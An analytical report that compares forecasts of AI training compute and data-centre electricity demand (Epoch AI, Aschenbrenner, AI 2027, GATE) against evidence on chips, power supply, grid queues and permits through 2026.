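3. The product is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.
4. Spread over ten years of use, that makes 10²³ FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware.

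The starting value in 2025 is 10¹⁸, so hardware could improve by a factor of 100,000. However, that value comes from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, while the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. If both used 16-bit numbers, the ceiling would be about 10²² and hardware could improve by a factor of 10,000 (own calculation). *GATE* lets users move the ceiling by a factor of 100 in either direction, which covers the difference. Whichever value they choose, hardware in the model gets close to the ceiling only after decades of improvement, so the ceiling has almost no effect on results for the next few years.

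*GATE* has a second energy limit, on the heat that computers release. It caps the world's usable computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what chips at the limit of efficiency could do with 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This much sunlight is about 1.6 million GW, roughly 80 times the power humanity uses for all purposes (own calculation). The cap prevents absurd results in the distant future, but a shortage of power stations would stop the growth of computing long before it reached the cap.

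The closest thing in *GATE* to a shortage is its adjustment cost, which makes computing more expensive the faster the world adds it. The cost of adding hardware rises with an exponent χ, which Epoch AI sets above 2 because chip factories take around two years to build and need specialised equipment. With χ at 3 and an adjustment time of one year, doubling the world's computing within a year would cost 2.3 times the normal price of the hardware, and tripling it 4.3 times (own illustration). A user could raise χ to represent the slow construction of power lines, but the world could still double its computing in a year at some price, so a model of this kind cannot represent a queue that no payment shortens.

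In its basic version, the model also assumes that a single planner with perfect foresight decides all investment for the benefit of society. Such a planner would order power stations years before the chips needed them, whereas actual utilities are more hesitant. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain about how much computing is needed for automation, which can delay investment, but the model still doesn't track power stations separately, so it can't represent a shortage of them.

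Davidson's model and *GATE* thus improve on Cotra's by giving the long-run price of computing a physical basis, but they share its weakness in handling a power shortage in the 2020s or 2030s. If AI data centres received only half the power they needed in 2028, neither energy limit in *GATE* would change the result.

### Chips and power as a separate condition

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the opposite choice and gave the physical build-out its own probability in an essay for a contest about whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. The contest required AI to perform nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They also required it to be in use on a large scale.

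They listed ten conditions and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| **Production of chips and power expands massively** | **46%** |
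| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. If sufficient chips and power were certain, it would be 0.9% (own calculation, 0.4% ÷ 0.46), still below 1%, so the authors' scepticism does not depend on electricity. The 16% for running costs lowers the product most.

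To get the 46%, they considered seven levels of power need, from under 1 GW to over 10,000 GW, and treated them as equally likely. They then guessed how likely the world would be to build each amount in time.

| Power needed for AI | Chance of enough power | Chance of enough chips | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 GW | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 10 GW | 95% | 90% | 86% |
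| 100 GW | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| 1,000 GW | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 10,000 GW | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 10,000 GW | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| **Average** | **57%** | **51%** | **46%** |

The authors give power alone a 57% chance of growing enough and chips alone 51%. The combined chance is only a little lower, at 46%, because power and chips tend to fall short in the same scenarios. If AI needs 1,000 GW, it also needs about 100 million silicon wafers, which the authors thought would be even harder to get. Guaranteeing power but not chips would raise the combined chance to 51% and the forecast's total probability from 0.40% to 0.44% (own calculation). By these numbers, solving electricity would achieve very little unless chip production also grew.

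Some of the guesses now look too low. The world's AI data centres already needed more than 10 GW by January 2026, so the 10 GW row has come true. Epoch AI's range for the United States alone is 30 to 80 GW in 2030, so a 67% chance of 100 GW worldwide by 2043 seems pessimistic. The rows from 1,000 GW upwards are much harder to judge. They make up three-sevenths of the weight but add almost nothing to the average, so the result depends mainly on how likely it is that so much power will be needed.

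Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also count the electricity needed to run enough transformative AI to matter, which Cotra's model leaves out. Her model estimates when someone could afford to train it. They estimated that AI doing 10% of the world's work would need 30 to 3,000 GW, on hardware 100 times as efficient as the H100. They expected such hardware by 2038. At the 2.7-year doubling time that Ho and colleagues cite, it would arrive around 2041 (own calculation), when chips would be within about a factor of two of the estimated efficiency limit. If transformative AI means economic growth ten times faster, a forecast should include the power to run it, and a date based on training alone could be years too early.

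Treating power as a separate condition makes the assumption about it explicit, and a reader who disagrees can replace the 57% with another number. But the estimate covers only whether the power arrives by 2043, so a shortage that delayed AI from 2042 to 2044 would count as a failure, just like one that prevented it for the rest of the century.

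## Why the same training run needs 6 GW in one forecast and 100 GW in another

To forecast electricity demand from compute, you need to estimate how much electricity each unit of compute uses. Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner seem to disagree widely on this. Both extend the growth of AI training to about 2030 and project a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI expects the run to draw 6 GW, while *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, puts the cluster's demand at 100 GW.

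### From 100 GW down to 6 GW

The gap closes if one applies Epoch AI's assumptions to Aschenbrenner's cluster one at a time (own calculation).

| Assumption | Change | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's cluster, 100 million H100e at 1 kW each | | 100 GW |
| 80 million H100e | ÷ 1.25 | 80 GW |
| 1.7 kW per H100 | × 1.7 | 136 GW |
| Chips four times as efficient | ÷ 4 | 34 GW |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | ÷ 2 | 17 GW |
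| A run three times as long | ÷ 3 | 5.7 GW |

The 80 million is 5,000 times the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Together the changes make a factor of 17.6.

Better chips and shorter numbers reduce the energy needed for each operation, though shorter numbers help only if the model learns as well from coarser arithmetic. A longer run uses the same total energy but spreads it over seven months instead of two and a half. At full power throughout, Epoch AI's run would use about 29 TWh. Aschenbrenner's cluster, working with 16-bit numbers, could finish the same 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 58 days and would use about 140 TWh. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 4.7 in the energy per operation, and the remaining factor of 3.75 comes from the larger cluster and the shorter run (own calculation).

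Aschenbrenner's 1 kW already allows for some efficiency gains. He cites an estimate of 1.4 kW for an H100 with its share of the data centre, then rounds down to 1 kW for the whole table. That is a 1.4-fold improvement, or 6% a year over six years (own calculation). He expected little more because chips were already specialised for AI and used low-precision number formats, and because cooling, networking and storage took about half the power.

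His 100 GW is also better understood as the power that goes with a trillion dollars of investment than as a requirement, which is how Epoch AI treats 6 GW. If chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect companies to use just as much power and get more computing from it. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 100 GW would support a training run of about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP (own calculation), 17.6 times the size of the one in its forecast.

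Situational Awareness also lists experiments, failed runs and other models among the reasons for building the cluster, and such work takes most research computing. A chart in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts final training runs below 25% of research and development computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI. A company that uses 6 GW to train a model will therefore want considerably more power in total.

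### The forecasts on one scale

The next table compares the forecasts. An asterisk marks figures calculated for this report, and a dash means the forecast does not use that figure.

| Forecast | Year | FLOP | H100e | Power | Run length | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, largest run | 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 13 million* | 6 GW | 7 months | 425* |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, largest run | 2030 | grows 4- to 5-fold a year | – | 4–16 GW | about 200 days* | – |
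| Situational Awareness, largest cluster | 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹* | 100 million | 100 GW | 58 days* | 1,000 |
| Dean, Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 million* | 1.3 GW* | 11 months | 700 |
| Dean, all AI chips in the world | December 2027 | – | 100 million | 62 GW | – | 620* |
| Biological anchors, example run | 2048 | 10³³ | 48 billion* | 300 GW* | 300 days* | 6* |

Epoch AI's run needs only 13 million H100e because it lasts three times as long as Llama's and each chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Dean counts 16-bit operations. The same hardware would do twice as many in 8-bit format, so Agent-2's training run would be 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP if counted the way Epoch AI does.

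Cotra's model has no power figure of its own, so the last row uses the example from the previous section. In that example each H100e draws 6 watts, which shows how much such a long forecast depends on efficiency.

### Better chips and shorter numbers

Epoch AI's fourfold gain in hardware efficiency looks cautious. It requires growth of 26% a year for six years, the rate Epoch AI later found for a broad set of machine learning chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found faster growth for the best chips. It measured them in 16-bit format, so the 40% excludes the gain from shorter number formats. Six years at that rate would make chips 7.5 times as efficient and reduce the 6 GW to about 3 GW (own calculation).

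Trends for whole installations fall in about the same range:

- The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* has its power doubling every ten. Computing per watt has therefore grown by about 43% a year (own calculation).
- In a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year while their power doubled. That is a gain of 25% a year (own calculation).

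Aschenbrenner's concern about everything around the chip also looks weaker now. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts of IT power. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.4 to cover cooling and electrical losses at peak, which brings the site total to about 2,900 watts per GB200, or 1,160 per H100e. The same method gives about 2,000 watts for an H100, somewhat above Epoch AI's 2024 figure. A site with GB200s therefore needs 1.75 times less power than one with H100s for the same computing. The processor accounts for only a factor of 1.5, and the rest comes from servers that use less power around each processor (own calculation).

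Hardware available in 2025 had already come close to the 1 kW that Aschenbrenner used for 2030. To reach Epoch AI's 425 watts by 2030, efficiency would have to improve by about 22% a year from the GB200 (own calculation), which is slower than any of the trends above.

The switch to 8-bit numbers also seems to have come early. *AI Chip Sales* measures chips by their 8-bit speed because Epoch AI, which published it, believes major laboratories now widely use that format for training. It doesn't give the share of a typical run that uses 8-bit numbers, so the full factor of 2 remains an approximation. Developers can also make this gain only once, since a second halving would require 4-bit numbers.

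### Whether runs are still getting longer

Run length is less certain than either kind of efficiency. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 frontier language models released after 2020. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At that pace, a 72-day run in 2024 implies a seven-month run by late 2027, well before Epoch AI's forecast assumes runs that long (own calculation).

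The trend can't continue much beyond that, because runs that start later benefit from better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the trade-off, which in its simplest form is:

effective training ∝ T × e^(−gT)

Here T is the length of the run in years and g is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The first term accounts for the benefit of a longer run, and the second for the disadvantage of starting early. The best length is 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years (own calculation), which matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months.

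On these estimates, training times reach the limit in May 2027, but the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so they may already have stopped growing. Public information about leading models has become too scarce to settle this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

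Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW would rise to 12 GW if runs stayed at 100 days and fall to just under 5 GW if they grew to 8.6 months. Combining those run lengths with hardware gains of 26 to 40% a year gives 2.5 to 12 GW for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (own calculation). Ostrovsky's more recent figure of 10 GW for the end of the decade falls within this range, but he extrapolates it from the growth of training power and does not specify the size of the run.

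An estimate close to 100 GW is hard to reach for this run. Even if chips never improved beyond the GB200 and the run lasted only 100 days, 8-bit training would need about 33 GW (own calculation).

A scenario in which research speeds up shouldn't also assume very long training runs to save power, because faster progress makes the best run shorter. This is a problem for AI 2027, where Agent-2 trains for 11 months, already longer than the 8.6-month limit. Training it in 8.6 months would take 1.7 GW instead of 1.3 GW. Dean also has AI making research four times as fast by early 2027. If methods improved four times as fast as in Epoch AI's estimate, the best run would last less than three months, and the same computation would draw over 5 GW (own calculation). Developers can reduce this problem by changing methods or adding chips partway through a run, and Epoch AI thinks adding chips is possible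 with some engineering effort.

### AI 2027's watts against the chips sold

Dean forecast 18 million H100e and 15 GW of power for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but that all those chips would need about 30 GW, twice Dean's figure and roughly the peak demand of New York State.

The 30 GW is not a meter reading. Epoch AI took the number of chips of each type, multiplied it by their maximum rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 for everything else on the site. The 2.5 is a rounded version of three factors that Epoch AI derived from reference designs and industry figures:

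1. The server needs 1.53 times the power of its processors.
2. All IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers.
3. The site needs 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment.

The product is 2.44. Real sites vary, partly because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency.

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement between published figures, but little of the gap between 15 and 30 GW, because Dean and Epoch AI both mean the peak demand of whole data centres. The figure of more than 10 GW that The Decoder reported for January 2026 appears to cover only the chips. The power figures in Epoch AI's sales database use the chips' own ratings, and the whole site needs at least twice as much.

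Delays between sale and installation don't explain the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The 30 GW figure implies an average of 1,500 watts per H100e, at which these would need 24 GW or 18 GW (own calculation). Even the lower figure exceeds Dean's 15 GW, which was for 18 million H100e.

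The main cause is that Dean allows too little power for the equipment around each chip. His 1,000 watts for an H100 would not cover even the chip and its share of the server, and Epoch AI's figure for the whole site is 1.7 times as high. His 1,700 watts for the B200 is too low by about the same factor, since the GB200, which uses the same processor, needs the 2,900 watts calculated above. Most of the remaining difference comes from the slightly larger stock of chips. Dean's error is therefore in his starting figure for power per chip, and the improvement he expected from one generation to the next was, if anything, cautious.

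Epoch AI's multiplier could be too high. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie puts processors' share of energy use in the largest data centres at 50 to 60%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.7 to 2 and would reduce the 30 GW to 20 to 24 GW (own calculation). Her percentages describe energy use, though, and a site needs more cooling at its peak than on average, so the multiplier for peak power could be higher. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, expected about 21 GW for 2025 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. All of these estimates are higher than Dean's forecast, by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.

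OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW offers a partial check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts it to 1.74 million H100e, or about 1,100 watts each. If the 1.9 GW was IT power, as is likely, the whole sites needed about 1,500 watts per H100e (own calculation), the same as the world average. The figures agree partly because Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications to convert power into chips. But Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing from the company's reported $16 billion of cloud spending and got a broadly similar result.

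### What 100 million H100e would need

At 1,500 watts each, the 100 million H100e that AI 2027 expects by December 2027 would need 150 GW instead of 62. This is too high as a forecast, because most of those chips would be newer and more efficient. A better estimate treats each year's chips separately (own calculation):

| Chips | H100e | Watts per H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 1,500 | 30 GW |
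| Made in 2026, as efficient as the GB200 | 25 million | 1,160 | 29 GW |
| Made in 2027, 25% more efficient | 55 million | 930 | 51 GW |
| **Total** | **100 million** | **1,100** | **110 GW** |

The 25% is Dean's own assumption for Nvidia's R200, part of the Rubin generation. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin chips, so their power use in large data centres is still known mostly from specifications. If the average efficiency of all installed chips instead improved by 26 to 40% a year from its 2025 level, 100 million H100e would need 77 to 94 GW (own calculation). Those rates are for new chips, and the average for all installed chips could improve more slowly because old chips stay in use.

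AI chip production seems likely to keep up with Dean's forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than the growth Dean forecasts for yearly production.

Correcting the power per chip raises the other power figures in AI 2027 proportionally. The leading company would need about 18 GW in December 2027 instead of 10, and the United States nearly 90 GW instead of 50. If AI data centres got only the 62 GW in the original forecast, they could run about 56 million of the 100 million H100e (own calculation).

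## Whether power supply is keeping up with the forecasts

The forecasts disagree about how fast companies can get power, as well as how much each chip needs. Aschenbrenner puts the largest cluster at 10 GW in 2028, and AI 2027 puts its leading company at about 10 GW at the end of 2027. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI expected no single campus to pass 5 GW by 2030. By late 2026, enough large data centres were running to check these forecasts.

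### The largest site

xAI (now part of SpaceX) still had the largest site in September 2026, Colossus 2, with about 0.95 GW of IT power. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, as Epoch AI finds it has since mid-2024, the largest site will reach 10 GW in mid-2029 and 100 GW in spring 2032 (own calculation). Adding cooling and electrical losses to the IT power would bring both dates forward by about five months. Either way, Aschenbrenner's schedule for power is ahead of the trend, by roughly a year at 10 GW and nearly two at 100 GW.

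Aschenbrenner's schedule for computing has held up better. He expected 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and Colossus 2 has 1.1 million, according to the Epoch AI data in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. The last two columns of the table are projections (own calculation) in which power keeps doubling every ten months and computing capacity every seven.

| Size of the largest site | Situational Awareness | On the power trend | On the computing trend |
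|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, or 1 million H100e | 2026 | October 2026 | reached in 2026 |
| 10 GW, or 10 million H100e | 2028 | mid-2029 | September 2028 |
| 100 GW, or 100 million H100e | 2030 | spring 2032 | August 2030 |

Both trends are based on little more than two years of data, and the last row extends them by more than six doublings. The sites under construction also fall short of the trends. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, when the computing trend would require about 12 million (own calculation). Kiplinger's ranking for 2030 still puts that site first.

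That ranking leaves out a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its size as 10 GW. Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni* gives it as up to 8 GW of IT power, with the first part opening in 2028. That first part will probably be far smaller than 8 GW, so the campus may not reach 10 GW by the date Aschenbrenner forecast. It could easily exceed Epoch AI's forecast of 5 GW by 2030.

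Capacity figures for single sites can be misleading. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, reports that Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana already has 1,632 MW live, which would make it the largest site. But Hyperion is missing from Kiplinger's current top five, and Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* ranks a 921 MW campus in Virginia third, so Heffernan's figure may be for planned capacity. The Virginia campus has 16 buildings, and its main tenants are Meta and Microsoft, so a large site may not provide one developer with a large cluster for a training run.

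### The largest company

OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so it has so far kept almost exactly to the path of the fictional leading company in AI 2027. Its capacity had roughly tripled in each of the previous two years, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, and reaching that would take somewhat slower growth of 2.5-fold a year. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each at the end of 2026. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW a year earlier. AI 2027's leader would have 4.5 GW at the end of 2026 if it grew at a steady rate from 2 to 10 GW (own calculation).

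With 10 GW, OpenAI would fall slightly short of the computing power in the scenario, because AI 2027 assumes too little power per chip. If 12 GW counts only IT power, whole sites would need about 17 GW. At the previous section's corrected average of 1,100 watts per H100e, those sites could run about 15 million H100e, the low end of the scenario's 15 to 20 million. If 12 GW covers whole sites, they could run only 11 million (own calculation).

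SpaceX might get there too. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, expect the company to grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the forecast and keeps its list of suitable sites behind a paywall. Their public argument is mostly about speed:

- SpaceX built the 300 MW Colossus 1 in 122 days, in an existing factory.
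- Its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines with about 495 MW in February 2026 to 69 turbines with more than 1.2 GW in July.
- A new building called MiniHard was on course to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up.

The Southaven plant added about 0.14 GW a month, well short of the pace SpaceX would need. Adding 8 GW in a year takes 0.67 GW a month, nearly five times as much (own calculation). SpaceX would have to run about five such projects at once, all with land, gas and permits. All US data centres together added only 8.5 GW in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

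Money is the other difficulty. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, Musk's target would cost $300 to $500 billion in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to provide some of the financing and customers to pay $30 to $50 billion a year for each gigawatt, enough to recover the cost quickly. They also expect customers to be able to cancel with 90 days' notice, which makes the contracts easier to sign but leaves SpaceX with the debt if demand falls.

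Even if SpaceX succeeded, it would not have 10 GW for its own models. The forecast assumes that half of the capacity added in 2027 goes to paying customers. SpaceX already rents all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so adding the two companies' totals would count that power twice.

### Stargate's progress

Much of OpenAI's expansion depends on Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 to invest up to $500 billion over four years. In April 2026, Epoch AI found 0.3 GW operating at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and six more US sites under active construction. It projected more than 9 GW by 2029, about 30 times what was running. The two sites with the most planned computing power now depend heavily on permits for gas.

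The power company VoltaGrid first had a permit for 709 MW of gas engines at a data centre campus in Shackelford County, Texas, less than half of what the campus needs. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas replaced it in November 2026 with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW. Construction of the data centre was already well under way by then. In late 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned on-site gas plant above 1 GW.

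The other is Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site. According to Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*, it needs up to 2.45 GW of on-site power to open in 2028. For 5.1 million H100e, that is about 480 watts each (own calculation), close to the 425 watts Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumes for 2030. The developers first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators. After local opposition, they proposed fuel cells, which still need gas, a pipeline and environmental permits. State regulators then blocked the pipeline.

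Oracle, the main tenant, has since issued a force majeure notice, which protects it financially if events outside its control delay or stop the project. The Week's *Data centers* describes such notices as unusual. Construction of the buildings has continued, so they could be finished but have no electricity. The site was Epoch AI's best candidate for the largest site of 2028.

### All data centres

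Goldman Sachs expects total US data centre capacity to reach about 95 GW at the end of 2027, more than double the level two years earlier. It forecasts additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027.

Data centres often open late. In the past, about 72% of those due within the following four quarters opened on time. Goldman Sachs now expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% over two years. Shortages of labour and equipment are the most common causes of delay. Developers also drop projects because they apply in several regions and build in only one.

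The 95 GW probably already allows for these delays, although Goldman Sachs describes the additions as scheduled. The 13.6 GW for 2026 almost equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW expected, after adjustment, in the rest of the year. If so, developers' own plans add up to much more than 95 GW.

That would leave about 50 GW of new US capacity in 2026 and 2027. With its original power figures, the AI 2027 scenario would need about 38 GW of that, since Dean puts four-fifths of the world's AI power in the United States. With the corrected power per chip, it would need about 65 GW, more than all the new data centre capacity in the country. If the discount still applied, new capacity would be only about 26 GW, too little for either version (all own calculations).

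Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, puts the worldwide power demand of all data centres at 104 GW in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. It does not give AI's share in gigawatts, but it forecasts electricity use by type of server, and the next table divides the gigawatts in the same proportion (own calculation). Gartner gives no power figure for 2027, so the table assumes that power demand grows as fast as electricity use.

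| Year | All data centres | AI share of server electricity | AI data centres | AI 2027, original | AI 2027, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 104 GW | 33% | 34 GW | 15 GW | – |
| 2026 | 132 GW | 47% | 62 GW | 29 GW | – |
| 2027 | 164 GW | 56% | 92 GW | 62 GW | 110 GW |

The result for 2025 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW, so the method is probably not far off. It could overstate AI's share, since ordinary servers tend to run further below their rated power. But AI 2027's figures are for December, when capacity is above the year's average. On these numbers, the world passes 62 GW about a year before Dean expected, but still cannot quite run the 100 million H100e he wanted to power with it.

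One count suggests that the chips are arriving even faster. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI tracked more than 60 large AI data centres in July 2026, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100e (own calculation), more than AI 2027 expects for the end of 2026. But to reach that total, the stock would have had to more than double in seven months, faster than chip sales were growing. The count includes sites still under construction, which may explain part of the increase.

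The more ambitious AI forecasts exceed Gartner's figure of 290 GW for all data centres in 2030. In Aschenbrenner's table, AI alone uses about 485 GW, as much power as the United States generates. The AI Futures Project estimated 435 GW, and even its reduced estimate of 300 GW is slightly above Gartner's total. The 120 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI derived from Nvidia's chips is well below it.

### Queues and permits

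The slowest step is often the grid connection. The median wait for US power plants to connect almost tripled between 2005 and 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia.

Texas used to be the easy place to build data centres. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the combined demand of large customers waiting to connect to the state's main grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW by June 2026. The later figure is more than five times the grid's record peak, and about 90% of it was for data centres. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel,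 2025) reports that the state approved little more than 1 GW in the year to December 2025.

The queue greatly overstates real demand, because it includes duplicate applications and many projects without a customer. In mid-2024, the utility AEP had 35 GW in its Ohio queue, 68% of it from applicants who did not control the land they wanted to build on. Such applications still slow down serious projects, because planners cannot tell which projects are serious and hesitate to charge other customers for upgrades that may go unused.

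In late summer 2026, Texas stopped issuing permits for new data centres. McEntush attributes the pause to the queue, an election, and anger about noise, water and electricity bills. It did not help developers that only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey on the resources they use.

The pause on permits for on-site gas plants lasted about two months. When it ended in November, Texas approved about 5 GW of new plants within days, bringing the total with permits to about 26 GW. For most projects, the delay is small compared with the 18 to 24 months it takes to build a data centre. Politics could matter more, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised in her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state has new rules, though she says she cannot stop projects that already have permits. Cleanview expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office in January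 2027.

Oregon went further in October, when Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to stop issuing environmental permits for new and expanded data centres. Only Virginia has more hyperscale data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026), but those in Oregon used about 1.3 GW on average (own calculation, from 11.1 TWh a year). The direct effect on any forecast is slight. If larger states followed, the effect would be considerable, because the forecasters who studied supply looked at turbines, queues and chips and gave little weight to voters.

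### Ways around the grid

Developers have a strong incentive to avoid the grid connection queue by generating their own power. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 400 MW site six months early would bring in $2.0 to $2.4 billion (own calculation), which would cover a lot of expensive electricity. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity for data centres.

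If companies built all their planned on-site power on time, power would hardly limit any forecast before 2030 except Aschenbrenner's. But much of it has not gone beyond plans, and turbines and engines have long waiting lists. A 2 GW plant would need 500 engines of the common small type. An air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, and the permit for on-site power delayed one Stargate site in 2025. A data centre without a grid connection can also depend on a pipeline, as in New Mexico. According to Pandey and colleagues, nearly every major AI cluster outside Musk's companies still ran on grid power in December 2025.

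The other way is to use the grid when it has power to spare. Half of the time in 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid was idle. Texas regulators have begun to let data centres draw on nearby power plants if they use less of that power when supply is tight. In May 2026 they approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant on condition that it can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator. They set the same condition for two data centres beside a wind farm, and the second must also be able to disconnect completely.

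These cases support Epoch AI's argument for flexible demand, but they cover only a few sites of under about a gigawatt each, far less than the 76 GW in the study Epoch AI cited. Sites with their own backup power can also accept such terms more easily, so flexibility partly depends on the same engines and turbines that other buyers are trying to get.

### Chips waiting for power

If power is scarcer than chips, some finished chips should be sitting unused, whereas a chip shortage should leave powered data center halls empty. Since October 2026, some direct evidence has emerged of chips sitting unused for lack of power.

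Business Insider reported that month, citing internal documents, that Amazon's cloud division had bought Nvidia racks it could not yet switch on. The company expected racks worth about $5 billion in August and about $3 billion in each following month, and was keeping some in warehouses. 龙 relays in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that the data centres had space for the racks but too little power to run them. This is almost exactly the evidence that would show that power is the binding constraint.

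The report is limited as evidence because, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out, it does not establish that all of the racks are idle. Amazon says it is good practice to store hardware near where it will be installed. The amounts are also modest. Deliveries from August to October would come to about $11 billion. Servers cost about $15 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW training run, so even if every rack was waiting for power, the shortfall would be about 0.7 GW (own calculation). AI data centres worldwide had over 40 times that much power at the end of 2025.

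Other evidence also suggests that power is scarcer than chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that he has chips he cannot install because there are too few finished buildings. CSIS wrote, apparently in early 2025, that large cloud companies could not power all the chips they owned, and called electricity the tightest limit on US computing. Gartner also says that power now constrains AI capacity. Only 1.4% of data-centre space in the eight largest US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, which is hard to explain if power is plentiful and chips are scarce.

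Some of these shortages concern construction more than electricity. Tu (2026), in *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*, quotes the chairman of Delta Electronics, a maker of power equipment, who blames the slow construction on a lack of both power and technicians who can install high-voltage systems. Amazon is paying for workers' housing in West Texas because plumbers and electricians are scarce there. Building another power station would not fix a shortage of workers, but that shortage has the same effect on a forecast of computing power as a shortage of electricity.

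Chips seem to be scarce as well. Amazon takes ownership of racks early because it fears losing them to competitors, and it would have little reason to hurry if only power were short. Older chips have also kept their value. The price of renting a B200 rose about 40% between January and October 2026, and even the A100, two generations older, still rents for a good price. If power were the only limit, owners would be replacing these chips with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity.

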